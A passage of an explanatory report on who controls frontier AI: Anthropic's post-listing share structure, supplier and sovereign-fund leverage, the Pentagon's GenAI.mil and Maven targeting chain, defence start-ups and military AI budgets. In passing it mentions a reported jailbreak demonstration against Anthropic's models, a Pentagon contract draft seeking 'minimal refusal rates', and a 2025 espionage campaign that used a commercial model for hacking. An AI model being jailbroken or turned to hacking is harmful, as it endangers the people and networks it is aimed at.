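The general vote elects the three directors whom the trust does not choose, and the founders' single share is enough to win it. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic warned buyers of Class A stock that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to shareholders. Before the listing, one group of investors had elected its own director, the venture capitalist Yasmin Razavi, but no class of outside investors has a reserved seat now. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) gives an estimate, taken from the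 final prospectus, that Anthropic kept about $117 billion from the listing and a private sale alongside it. Investors had less formal control afterward than before.

Class F gives the founders more lasting control than ten-vote shares would. By Lichtenberg's figures, each of the seven founders holds about 240 million ordinary shares, and together they own roughly a tenth of the company. With ten votes a share, the formula above would give them about 53% of the votes. But each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake, which would cut the figure to about 17%. The Class F share carries 50.1% of the votes however much stock the founders own, and issuing more stock does not dilute it.

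If most of the founders cannot agree how to vote, their share's votes follow the split among Class A holders, so ordinary shareholders would decide. The founders' share disappears once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the founders' company for 90 days. After that, directors would serve staggered three-year terms, according to a Reuters report in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). Only about a third of the seats would come up for election each year, which would slow a hostile takeover. The trust's share has no expiry date, so the trust's influence should grow as founders leave.

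Because the trust controls the board, Nasdaq's rules exempt Anthropic from some of the usual requirements for independent directors. Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the board's nominations and governance committee. Trustees must notify that committee before they appoint a new trustee. The trust chose both members of the board's safety and risk committee, Vas Narasimhan of the drug company Novartis and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

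### Suppliers that own shares

After the listing, Amazon held 14.6% of Anthropic's stock and Google held 13.4%, all without ordinary votes. The underwriters' extra shares diluted both stakes slightly. *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a contract limits Google's stake to 15%. Amazon invested about $8 billion from 2023 onwards, added $5 billion in 2026 and agreed to invest up to $20 billion more. It also sells Anthropic's Claude models to its cloud customers. Anthropic has promised to spend over $100 billion on Amazon's chips and cloud services over a decade, so much of Amazon's investment comes back to it as revenue.

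Other suppliers have also invested. Anthropic (2026) lists seven buyers in the $26 billion private sale: Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC. According to Zinner, five of them already sell Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. All seven received non-voting stock, so any influence they have must come from contracts.

Some of these contracts give suppliers ways to put pressure on Anthropic. Rijo (2026) reviews the company's filings in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's debt in place of cash rent for chips, normally at 9% interest but at 13% for notes issued during a "Breach Period". Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on Anthropic's revenue. AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of stock as Anthropic received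 and installed its chips. These terms reward Anthropic for growing quickly and using more hardware. Anthropic redacted large parts of the agreements, including the revenue targets.

Anthropic is less exposed to this pressure than it was a year ago. The listing is part of the reason, since Google and AMD turned $12.5 billion of conditional funding into cash that Anthropic can spend without meeting any more targets. Mowshowitz puts its cash before the listing at $131 billion. With the new $117 billion, that would cover more than three years of commitments at the $70.7 billion rate due in the twelve months from September 2026. But its commitments total roughly $900 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, so it cannot do without its suppliers for long.

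If Amazon threatened to withhold compute, it would also put at risk a contract worth over $100 billion and the value of its Anthropic shares, on which it booked $16.8 billion of pre-tax gains in the first quarter of 2026 alone. Google, by contrast, trains competing models and might gain if Anthropic fell behind. Anthropic has reduced its dependence on both by renting compute from Microsoft and, as the figures for Colossus showed, from Musk's xAI. Google also owns part of xAI through SpaceX, so the same few companies are each other's shareholders, suppliers and rivals. In July, Google reported holding $94.1 billion of SpaceX stock, according to The Information's *Anthropic Considers Unusual Plan for Employee Stock Sales After It Goes Public*.

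Zinner makes the necessary qualification that a supplier's contractual rights do not show that it has ever used them to put pressure on Anthropic.

### Sovereign wealth funds

Sovereign wealth funds, which invest a state's money, own stakes in several laboratories. Nolan names funds from Singapore, Qatar and Abu Dhabi among Anthropic's backers. Abu Dhabi's MGX has also invested in OpenAI, and both MGX and Qatar's fund have put money into xAI. Some of the "private capital" behind American frontier AI therefore belongs to foreign governments.

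Much less is publicly known about the size of these stakes than about Amazon's or Google's, and the accounts of Anthropic's listing describe no special rights for the funds. Under Anthropic's share structure, a fund with Class A stock has part of the 49.9% of the vote that the founders can outvote, and a fund with Class N stock has no vote. A fund could still have negotiated rights to information or to take part in later investment rounds.

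In a 2025 memo to staff that later leaked, Amodei wrote that taking money from Gulf states would enrich authoritarian governments, but that Anthropic would struggle to stay at the frontier without it. Although he wanted their investment to be purely financial, he expected Anthropic's hope of further investment to give the funds some soft power over the company, even without voting rights.

### Whether investors have changed safety or military decisions

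There is good evidence that investors have changed how a laboratory governs itself. Microsoft's job offer helped reverse the dismissal of OpenAI's chief executive, and SoftBank made the size of its investment depend on OpenAI's legal form. Both actions affected who would later make decisions about the safety or military use of particular models, though neither was itself such a decision.

The closest case on military use involves a parent company. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the founders reportedly obtained a promise that the military would not use DeepMind's technology. Google's published AI principles later ruled out weapons, but Google dropped that commitment in February 2025. It is less clear that Google forced the change on DeepMind, because the laboratory's head, Demis Hassabis, was one of the two executives who signed the announcement.

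Anthropic's record is evidence against investor control. The company kept its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons during its dispute with the Pentagon, despite the threat to its business. Amazon's reported jailbreak demonstration did not depend on its shares in Anthropic. No public evidence shows Amazon or Google using money or compute to make Anthropic release a model, hold one back or accept a military contract.

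The rest is inference. Most plausibly, investors influence a laboratory without having to ask for anything, because a laboratory that must raise tens of billions of dollars has a reason to promise growth and to avoid sounding ready to slow down. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as playing down both the dangers of AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He says Anthropic presents using AI to improve AI as central to its business and tells investors that it would lose to rivals without it. Anthropic also treats slowing the frontier as a task for the whole industry and does not offer to slow down alone.

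Those passages fit the theory that capital markets push laboratories to move faster, but they also fit the simpler explanation that the founders believe what they wrote. Amodei and his colleagues can outvote every outside shareholder, so they cannot easily blame investors if Anthropic releases a model too early.

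## How a commercial model becomes a military capability

A laboratory's leaders can decide to sell its model to an army, but a general-purpose chatbot cannot monitor a drone's video feed or choose an aircraft for a strike. Somebody has to adapt the model for government work, install it on networks that hold secret data, connect it to that data and teach soldiers to use it. Different organisations pay for and own these layers.

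| Layer | Who pays | Who owns it | Who could withdraw it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General model | Investors and commercial customers | The laboratory | The laboratory, or a government by order |
| Government version | The Pentagon, up to a contract ceiling | The laboratory owns the underlying model | The laboratory or the Pentagon |
| Secure hosting | The Pentagon | Cloud companies, on networks the government controls | The cloud company or the Pentagon |
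| Platform that joins the model to military data | The Pentagon | Palantir, in Maven's case | Palantir or the Pentagon |
| Trained staff, doctrine and weapons | The Pentagon | The armed forces, though suppliers keep some of the software | Mostly the armed forces |

The last column is partly inference because the government blacked out much of the contracts it has released, and those contracts may limit when a supplier can stop.

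### The 2025 agreements

On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon announced agreements with Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. Albon (2025) reports in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* that the companies were to develop "agentic" workflows, in which a model carries out a task rather than only answering questions. The Pentagon named broad areas such as intelligence and business systems but no particular missions.

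A ceiling is the most the Pentagon can spend under a contract, and actual spending may be much lower. The four agreements' ceilings total $800 million, roughly what Anthropic spent on compute each week in the third quarter of 2026. The Pentagon was paying to adapt models already trained with private capital.

The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract documents, which it obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. The AI companies agreed to build prototypes for uses from logistics to "warfighting". Under the contracts, the Pentagon could give the companies test data, briefings on missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. The companies would brief officials on how well their models performed, comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy and take part in simulated crises. Google also agreed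 to explain how America's adversaries use AI.

Under these terms, the Pentagon takes advice on AI from the companies that sell it. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, objects most to a provision under which the laboratories forecast the risks of their own products, which she calls a conflict of interest. The Pentagon's reasoning, in the contract language, is that the laboratories can foresee the next wave of models and help it "avoid strategic surprise". This is probably true, but it doesn't address the conflict of interest.

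A February 2026 amendment to OpenAI's contract covers classified networks. OpenAI will place its engineers inside the military to help staff install and use its system. These engineers can work with combatant commands, the headquarters that run operations in a region or a field such as transport. The amendment has a section called "System Oversight", which the government blacked out completely. The released Google and xAI documents have no such section, but the government had not yet handed over those companies' agreements for classified networks, which may have one.

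One disputed clause would have affected how the model behaves. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reports on a version of OpenAI's contract that called for "minimal refusal rates", meaning a model that turns down as few requests as possible. OpenAI says this version was a draft, and that it rejected the wording and the Pentagon removed it.

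On 6 February both sides signed a paper indicating that OpenAI agreed to a contract with the same version number. A government lawyer told The Intercept that the text with the clause was the final one, but withdrew that confirmation hours later. (The Intercept is separately suing OpenAI over copyright.) OpenAI's account confirms that the Pentagon asked for such a model, but it is unclear whether OpenAI ever agreed to supply one.

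### GenAI.mil

Most military users use frontier models through GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal site for commercial chatbots. It opened in December 2025 with a government version of Google's Gemini, for a workforce of more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors. Officials had planned to add Claude, but the dispute over permitted uses ended that plan. ChatGPT and xAI's Grok became available on 31 August 2026, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026).

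Each model first had to clear Impact Level 5, the Pentagon's highest security standard for unclassified data. OpenAI's version is for paperwork such as travel forms and planning, policy and logistics documents.

The site has grown quickly. It had almost 1.7 million users by early July (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*) and more than two million in a single week by late September (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). Neither number measures how much work people do with it.

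### Classified networks

Secret work needs separate computers, and the Pentagon mostly rents these too. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), a study for the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, reports that in 2022 the Pentagon gave Google, Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon a shared cloud contract worth up to $9 billion and had awarded about $1 billion of it by early 2026. Military intelligence units use another set of cloud contracts, reportedly worth tens of billions of dollars over 15 years.

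Anthropic was the first frontier laboratory to put a model on classified networks, through a partnership with Palantir announced in November 2024. For more than a year the Pentagon depended on that one model. Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, later said he could not easily add others because connecting anything to such heavily protected systems takes a lot of work.

In May 2026 the Pentagon signed agreements for classified networks with seven companies, which the German broadcaster DW lists as OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, SpaceX and Reflection. The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"* also includes Oracle, for a total of eight. Anthropic was not among the companies.

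Reflection, a start-up, could matter more than its size suggests because it makes open-weight models. If the Pentagon holds a copy of such a model, the developer cannot take it back. A closed-weight laboratory probably cannot switch off a copy running on a network without an internet connection either, but it can stop supplying new versions, and the field moves so fast that an old model soon loses much of its value.

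### The Maven Smart System

Project Maven combines all these layers. The Pentagon started it in 2017 to have software search drone and satellite footage, because cameras were recording far more than analysts could watch. Google was an early partner but left in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took over. The project's main product is now the Maven Smart System, an on-screen map that brings together intelligence from many sources and lets the user act on it.

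CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains how a strike goes through the system:

1. Satellites, drones, radar and other sources feed in data. In 2024 the version at Central Command, which covers the Middle East, drew on 179 sources.
2. Computer-vision models, which recognise objects in images, mark possible targets with a yellow box.
3. A person checks the label and selects a target.
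4. The software ranks the aircraft and weapons nearby by distance, fuel and time to strike.
5. The user picks one, orders the strike and watches the result through the same screen.

Staff used to do this across eight or nine separate systems, moving information between them by hand. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, says analysts spent about 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it.

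Language models came later and run inside Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform. An analyst can ask questions in ordinary English, look for patterns across thousands of detections, or get suggested courses of action. Another tool helps staff decide which intelligence they may share with allies. CSIS takes much of this description from unpublished Palantir documents, so outsiders cannot check how well the tools work.

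Public money has paid for the platform at every stage. In May 2024 the Pentagon gave Palantir a five-year contract worth up to $480 million, and a year later raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion. The Marine Corps signed its own service-wide licence in September 2025, according to CDO Magazine. The Army's agreement with Palantir, which replaced 75 separate contracts and could reach $10 billion over ten years, also covers Maven licences. Palantir owns the platform and the military mostly rents it, which Toh and Mullins argue limits the military's ability to inspect the models and data pipelines behind its own decisions.

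In a memo of 9 March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a "program of record", which gives it its own line in the defence budget. Every combatant command was already using it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). In DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026), an anonymous former senior defence official worries that the Pentagon will be tied to Palantir for a decade if Maven becomes the main platform for commanding all forces.

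### Replacing the model inside Maven

In 2026 the Pentagon had to replace the language model in Maven while it was using the system in a war. Claude had supplied Maven's language abilities. After the designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, military suppliers had to remove it. (Courts have disagreed about the designation. An appeals court upheld it on 25 September, as Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports.)

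Michael said that by 10 September about 90% of the whole transition was complete, and that Palantir's Maven work had moved off Claude "months ago". He added that Maven's users preferred the newer ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok much faster than either (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Michael is a party to the dispute and has an interest in calling the change a success.

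Other accounts describe a slower change. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026) cites a BBC report of 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude. According to the report, this happened well after the target of the end of August because the model was embedded in so many systems. Three weeks later, Toh and Mullins still thought it unclear whether the military had found an adequate replacement.

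On either account, the military could replace the model within about eight months, and it kept Maven running in the meantime. Palantir trains no frontier model, but its software would be the hardest part of the chain to replace, because it contains the connections to the data and tens of thousands of people have learned its routines.

### What Maven has done in operations

American forces have used Project Maven tools to find targets in Iraq, Syria and Yemen and to identify targets in Ukraine, according to Toh and Ayoub. During the first 24 hours of the war with Iran in 2026, the United States used the Maven Smart System to help strike more than 1,000 targets. CSIS puts this at ten times what was possible before Maven. The number of strikes also depended on how many aircraft and missiles were in range and how long planners had to prepare, so the software can't account for the whole increase.

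The best-documented gain comes from the Scarlet Dragon exercises of 2023 and 2024. With about 20 people, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the output of the targeting team from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000 people and is widely considered the most efficient in American history. Conditions are easier in an exercise than in a war, but the hundredfold difference in staffing could be much smaller in combat and still be substantial.

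Other common claims have weaker support:

- An official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which produced computer-vision models for Maven, said that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. The official is anonymous, and the figure comes from Katrina Manson's 2026 book *Project Maven*.
- Palantir says the number of Maven users has doubled every six months for more than two years. CSIS used that rate to get from a reported 20,000 users in May 2025 to roughly 80,000 a year later. Nobody has published a count.
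- Press reports place Claude in the January 2026 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, but CSIS can say only that it ran through an unspecified Palantir system. The Wall Street Journal reported that Central Command used Anthropic's models in Iran for purposes including "target identification".

Speed and numbers also do not show whether the targets were the right ones. The Intercept reports that an American airstrike on the first day of the war killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren. When Bloomberg asked Dario Amodei whether Anthropic's tools had played a part, he said he did not know. His answer shows how little a laboratory may be able to see of its model's use inside a military platform, whatever limits the contract sets, but it does not connect Claude with that strike.

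### Private money for drones and command software

The frontier laboratories raised their money mainly to serve civilian customers. Venture capitalists, who buy stakes in young companies hoping to resell them at a much higher price, also fund firms that set out to sell to armed forces. The best known is Anduril. A group of technology entrepreneurs led by Palmer Luckey founded it in 2017 with money from investors including Founders Fund, the firm of Palantir's co-founder Peter Thiel. Anduril sells drones and munitions that run on its own software, Lattice, which finds and tracks targets and connects the machines to each other and to their operators.

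Anduril first used its Lattice software on surveillance towers along the Mexican border. The Space Force now uses it to combine surveillance data from space. Anduril also has contracts for the Air Force's programme to build largely self-flying combat aircraft. The military can own such an aircraft and still depend on the supplier for the software that makes it useful.

Palantir is older, and the state helped to start it. In-Q-Tel, the investment arm of the American intelligence agencies, invested about $2 million in an early funding round.

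Both companies are still small beside the established contractors. Toh and Ayoub found that in fiscal year 2025 Anduril took in $912 million of defence revenue and Palantir $903 million, compared with $76 billion for Lockheed Martin and $35 billion for RTX (formerly Raytheon). The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex* (2026) found that the Pentagon had earmarked more than $5.8 billion for nine notable AI companies in the last fiscal year.

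Investors value the newcomers based on purchases that the government has not yet made. A 2026 funding round valued Anduril at $60 billion, about 66 times its 2025 defence revenue. If a mature Anduril were worth three times its annual sales, it would need sales of $20 billion to justify the 2026 valuation, 22 times its 2025 defence revenue. At a growth rate of 50% a year, that would take nearly eight years. Anduril's median annual growth since 2016 has been 143%, but it started from a tiny base, and only governments can buy most of what it makes.

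A change in how the Pentagon buys weapons can be worth more to an Anduril investor than a better drone. Anduril and the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz have both campaigned for faster purchasing with fewer rules. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the nine companies' spending on defence lobbying rose from about $650,000 to $7.7 million in a decade. Michael Dodd, an assistant secretary of defense who is also a venture capital adviser, has told companies that "the Department's checkbook is open" if they move quickly from "concept to combat".

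Government decisions can also redirect this money quickly. *Pentagon's ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (Stone, 2026) reports that small defence AI start-ups began getting calls from generals and wealthy investors after the Pentagon dropped Anthropic. A frontier laboratory with tens of billions of dollars in civilian revenue can survive the loss of a $200 million contract. A company that makes only weapons has no civilian revenue to rely on, so the state has more power over defence start-ups than over the laboratories, even though private investors fund both.

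The two streams of money are starting to meet. In January 2026 the Pentagon opened a $100 million contest for technology that lets commanders direct swarms of drones. Applied Intuition, a maker of self-driving software, won a place with a plan to use an OpenAI model to turn spoken orders into instructions for the drones.

### Is access to the model enough?

If a frontier model were most of what an army needs, whoever controls access to models would control military power. Michael comes close to this view when he says relying on a model that had fallen behind the frontier would have put American troops at a disadvantage. GenAI.mil partly supports him, since two million people were using commercial models within a year of its launch without needing new weapons or a new command structure.

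Maven's history suggests the opposite. The Scarlet Dragon exercises began before Palantir brought Claude to classified networks, so most of that hundredfold saving in staff probably came from combining data and from computer vision. Computer vision accounts for the larger share of the gain in speed even in the anonymous official's figures. The Pentagon had plenty of money and willing companies, but it still took about six years to get from the start of Project Maven to those exercises.

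In 2026 Maven still had no formal training programme and too little compute, according to Emelia Probasco, a former Navy officer at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. She says this is because the armed services tend not to organise training, maintenance and doctrine until something becomes a program of record. She also thinks Maven grew so fast because it had so little structure, and worries that its new status as a program of record will stifle it. In April 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, found that the wider effort to connect all the forces' sensors and weapons still had no guiding framework. It also found that the services were duplicating work and that restrictive rules made data hard to share.

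The same gap exists in the office. One official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes with Claude at home. GenAI.mil could not reach the official's inbox, connect to other software or run agents. In July, however, the GenAI.mil task force had been teaching sailors in Hawaii to build agents, so access may vary. This is one anonymous person's estimate, but the comparison is useful because much of the difference lies in what the military lets the model access.

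Money and a capable supplier have not always produced a working military system. In 2018 the Army gave Microsoft a contract worth up to $22 billion for augmented-reality headsets. Microsoft never produced an effective prototype, and the Army moved the contract to Anduril. Autonomous drones that American start-ups sent to Ukraine made errors, were hard to repair and lost their way under fairly basic jamming.

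On this evidence, adoption is the harder step for most military work, and only some of that work needs a good model. Maven kept working after other companies' models replaced Claude, which fits this view, but those were frontier models too. Nobody has shown that an army could do as well with a two-year-old model, and model quality may matter more as agents take over longer tasks.

For hacking, access to a commercial model is already a large part of the capability. An attack on a computer network needs no drones, battlefield map or new doctrine, and the Chinese espionage campaign of 2025 used Anthropic's ordinary commercial product.

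## Whether private money has displaced state funding of military AI

Companies paid to create the general models that the Pentagon now uses, while the Pentagon pays to adapt them and to build the systems around them. People make three claims about this arrangement, one of which is that private money has taken over a job the state used to do. Each claim, if true, would produce a different pattern in the data.

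| Claim | What happens | What the data would show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Displacement | Private money replaces money the state would otherwise have spent on the same thing | The state cuts, cancels or never starts military AI work because a company already offers the product |
| Attraction | Private investment draws in more state money | The state starts or enlarges programmes because companies have something to sell |
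| Relocation | The state keeps spending, but general capability now comes from companies | Budgets hold steady or grow, while their mix moves from research on AI itself towards computing, adaptation and finished products |

It is hard to show that a government spent less on military AI because private money was available, since budgets record how much a government spends but seldom why. Ideally, a researcher would compare countries or technologies where commercial suppliers appeared early with similar ones where they appeared late. This is difficult for frontier AI because nearly all the leading laboratories are in two countries and grew up within a few years of each other.

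More than one claim can also be true. For example, the Pentagon might have stopped considering training its own general model while spending far more on drones.

### Sums that do not compare

Private AI investment, at more than $109 billion, is smaller than American spending on defence research, development, testing and evaluation, which Pruet and colleagues put at about $140 billion in 2025. Private investment is usually compared with the $3.3 billion of federal AI research funding, a comparison that leaves out defence.

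Neither comparison is very useful. The $140 billion covers nearly everything the Pentagon develops, from submarines to radios. Only $18.7 billion of the 2025 money went to what the Pentagon calls science and technology, meaning basic research, applied research and early technology development, according to the Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026). Most of the rest pays for prototypes, engineering and tests of particular systems, and AI's share of either category is unknown.

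The figures for private money overlap. Suppose an investor puts $1 billion into a laboratory, the laboratory spends it on renting chips for experiments, and the cloud company uses the rent to buy more chips. The same $1 billion is counted as private investment, research spending and capital expenditure, so adding the three figures gives $3 billion. Pruet and colleagues point out that the figures also have gaps, since the usual investment tallies do not fully capture what the hyperscalers spend on infrastructure, and the infrastructure figures leave out the pay of technical staff.

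The price of a finished drone includes some of the cost of its maker's earlier research, so adding a government purchase to the research spending already in the maker's accounts counts some of that research twice. The timing also differs, because Congress grants permission to commit money, often over several years, while a company's capital expenditure figure covers what it spent in a particular quarter or year.

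The trend in one country's defence research spending is slightly safer evidence. Pruet and colleagues give $78.1 billion for the United States in 2016, over seven times the total for all other members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The 2016 and 2025 figures may not use quite the same definition, and neither is adjusted for inflation. Still, the rise to $140 billion in 2025 is hard to reconcile with a general decline in military research funding while private AI was growing rapidly. It doesn't rule out displacement within AI, because state spending there might have grown even faster without the companies.

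### Why military AI has no stable budget line

Congress divides the defence budget by purpose, with separate accounts for research, procurement (buying equipment), and operations and maintenance. All of them fund AI. Lackey (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, explains that military headquarters mostly buy AI software as a recurring service, paid for with operations money. The Pentagon has a separate account for software, but it is still a limited pilot.

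The operations accounts that fund AI software also pay for training and maintenance, so the software competes with flying hours for money. In 2026 the war with Iran drained these accounts, and the Navy cut exercises and flight time. The White House asked Congress for $87.6 billion of emergency money in June, but the request had no dedicated funding for the AI software that the president had ordered agencies to adopt that same month. Lackey works for Onebrief, a company that sells such software, and acknowledges its commercial interest. If he is right about the accounts, AI software spending could dip in 2026 for reasons unrelated to private investment, and on a chart the dip would look the same as displacement.

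Budget labels cause trouble as well. The Pentagon's headline AI request for fiscal 2027, the year that began on 1 October 2026, is $58.5 billion. This total combines AI with the effort to connect the sensors and weapons of all the forces. The main parts are:

- $46.0 billion for computing infrastructure
- $6.8 billion for building AI into military platforms, systems and routine work
- $2.3 billion for the Maven Smart System and a related network for coordinating strikes
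- $2.2 billion for research and development of AI itself

Research on AI is therefore under 4% of the AI request. The total is also hard to compare with earlier years, because so much of it is a single multi-year request for data centres. Some related spending is secret. The Pentagon requested another $2.4 billion for "AI-enabled deterrence" and published almost nothing about what it would buy.

### The fiscal 2027 requests

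Three items in the Pentagon's April 2026 budget request drew most of the attention. The largest was $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), an office that tests drones and the software that coordinates them. DAWG had received $225.9 million the year before. It absorbed Replicator, a Biden-era program to buy thousands of cheap drones, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG*. The other two items were $29.5 billion for AI supercomputing and $4.2 billion for government-owned ("sovereign") AI infrastructure.

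The $29.5 billion and $4.2 billion computing requests, which news reports covered separately, are different lines of one plan. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) lists them among three lines that add up exactly to the $46.0 billion above, so they can be added to each other but not to the $46.0 billion. DAWG's money is not part of that total.

| Request for fiscal 2027 | Total | In the regular budget | In the special budget bill |
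| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defense Autonomous Warfare Group | $54.6 billion | $1.0 billion | $53.6 billion |
| AI supercomputers and secure data centres | $29.5 billion | None | $29.5 billion |
| AI infrastructure equipment, through the agency that runs defence networks | $4.2 billion | None | $4.2 billion |
| Operating money for the same infrastructure | $12.3 billion | None | $12.3 billion |
| Total | $100.6 billion | $1.0 billion | $99.6 billion |

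DAWG's funding could also be confused with the Pentagon's $54.0 billion total for autonomous and remotely operated systems, because the two amounts happen to be nearly equal. About $39.2 billion of DAWG's money counts towards that total, and the remaining $14.4 billion from the special bill is for defending against drones. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) gives a larger figure, which is consistent with adding $20.6 billion for counter-drone work to the $54.0 billion for autonomous systems.

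Much less of DAWG's request is for AI than its name suggests. Of the $53.6 billion, $16.9 billion would buy drones and other uncrewed systems, and $13.5 billion would pay for a supply network of leased sites and container-based equipment. Another $4.3 billion would pay for people, exercises and upkeep. The software and interfaces that let machines work together would get $4.5 billion. The Pentagon nevertheless put the entire sum under research and development, so an analyst who used that account to measure AI research would greatly overstate it.

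The request is about 240 times the previous year's funding, but the budget analyst Todd Harrison expects the Pentagon to spread the special-bill money over five years, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Where Things Stand with the Pentagon’s $350 Billion Reconciliation Request*. Spread evenly, that is about $10.7 billion a year, still 47 times the 2026 level.

### What Congress had approved

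Nearly 99% of the $100.6 billion depended on a bill that Congress had not passed by late November 2026. The administration wanted $350 billion for defence through reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass budget legislation with a simple majority instead of the 60 votes most bills need. The Pentagon's acting budget chief, Jules Hurst, said the department used this route for one-off increases and fast-changing technology because it would have more freedom over when to commit the money.

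Congress showed little enthusiasm for the $350 billion. By August, three of the four committees that handle defence spending had published bills, and none included it, according to Forecast International's *How Congress Is Reshaping the Pentagon's FY27 Spending Plans* (2026). Republican leaders were working on a smaller package with $60 billion for defence, mostly for costs of the Iran war such as replacing munitions. The Senate then postponed its vote on the budget plan that had to pass before the package could, according to CSIS's *Tracking FY 2027 Defense Appropriations, Reconciliation, and the Supplemental Request*.

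The regular budget was late too. Congress passed a stopgap law to fund the Pentagon until 11 December, and Hurst expected the final decisions to slip into the new calendar year, according to Breaking Defense (2026). The Pentagon can't normally start new programmes under a stopgap. That restriction could affect the $4.2 billion line, which had no money in fiscal 2025 or 2026, according to Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request*.

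On 23 November Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defence spending subcommittee, said Congress was "out of time" for reconciliation and the final defence total would probably be closer to $1 trillion than the $1.5 trillion the administration wanted (Beinart, 2026, *Coons*). Several Republicans had also doubted that the reconciliation bill had enough votes. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth offered no backup plan when a member of Congress asked how he would pay for DAWG if the bill stalled, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon’s Big Bet on Reconciliation Sparks Lawmaker Concerns*.

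The last full-year sum that Congress had approved for DAWG was still the $225.9 million for 2026. Congress could yet pay for some of the work through the regular budget. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* proposes extra money for drones and counter-drone technology, among other things. Outside the special bill, the Pentagon's own request included at most $12.5 billion for AI and command networks and $14.8 billion for autonomous systems, far less than the headline figures.

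The Pentagon can also take a long time to spend the money Congress approves. Congress gave it about $150 billion through reconciliation in July 2025, and almost a year later the department had committed only half. Figures for military AI spending on one programme could therefore differ widely, depending on whether they count what officials requested, what Congress approved, what the Pentagon committed to contracts or what it paid.

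### Studies of public and private research money

Economists have studied for decades whether public research money makes companies spend less of their own money (crowding out) or more (crowding in). Displacement in military AI would be the reverse effect, of private spending on state spending, so this research cannot settle whether it has happened. The research is still relevant to whether public and private money tend to be substitutes at all.

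In *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, first circulated in 2019, Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen test whether private research spending follows public spending on defence research. A simple correlation would be misleading, because governments may favour industries that were about to grow anyway. The economists therefore use changes in national defence budgets. When a country raises its military research spending after an attack or an election, aerospace gets a large share and food processing gets almost nothing, whatever the business prospects of either. They predict each industry's public funding from the national defence total and the industry's usual share of it, then check whether private research follows the predicted funding.

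"The Intellectual Spoils of War?" uses data on 26 industries in OECD countries over 23 years and on a separate set of French firms. In the 2019 version, a 10% rise in government-funded research led to 4.3% more privately funded research in the same industry. The later published version puts the figure at 5 to 6%. Companies also hired more researchers, so the extra money did not simply raise the pay of existing staff.

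The method may overstate the effect of research grants. If a bigger defence budget also brings bigger weapons orders, companies may do more research because they expect sales, and the method would wrongly attribute that research to the grants. This is a problem for anyone trying to isolate the effect of research money, but it may not matter much to a government deciding whether to spend more on defence.

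*Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2021) looks at individual companies that competed for the Air Force's research awards for small firms. In a conventional competition, officials specify the technology they want. From 2018 the Air Force also ran open competitions, in which firms proposed whatever they thought the service could use. Evaluators scored every proposal, and the researchers compared firms just above the cut-off for an award with firms just below it. Firms with such similar scores should be much alike, so later differences between them probably come from the award.

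Winning an open award raised a firm's chance of getting venture capital, and its chance of later winning an ordinary military contract, by roughly five to eight percentage points each. Winning a conventional award had no measurable effect on either, though it made firms more likely to win further conventional awards. Open competitions also attracted younger firms with less history of military work, but this difference in applicants does not seem to explain the whole result, so the design of a competition apparently matters as well as the money.

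### How far these results carry over to AI

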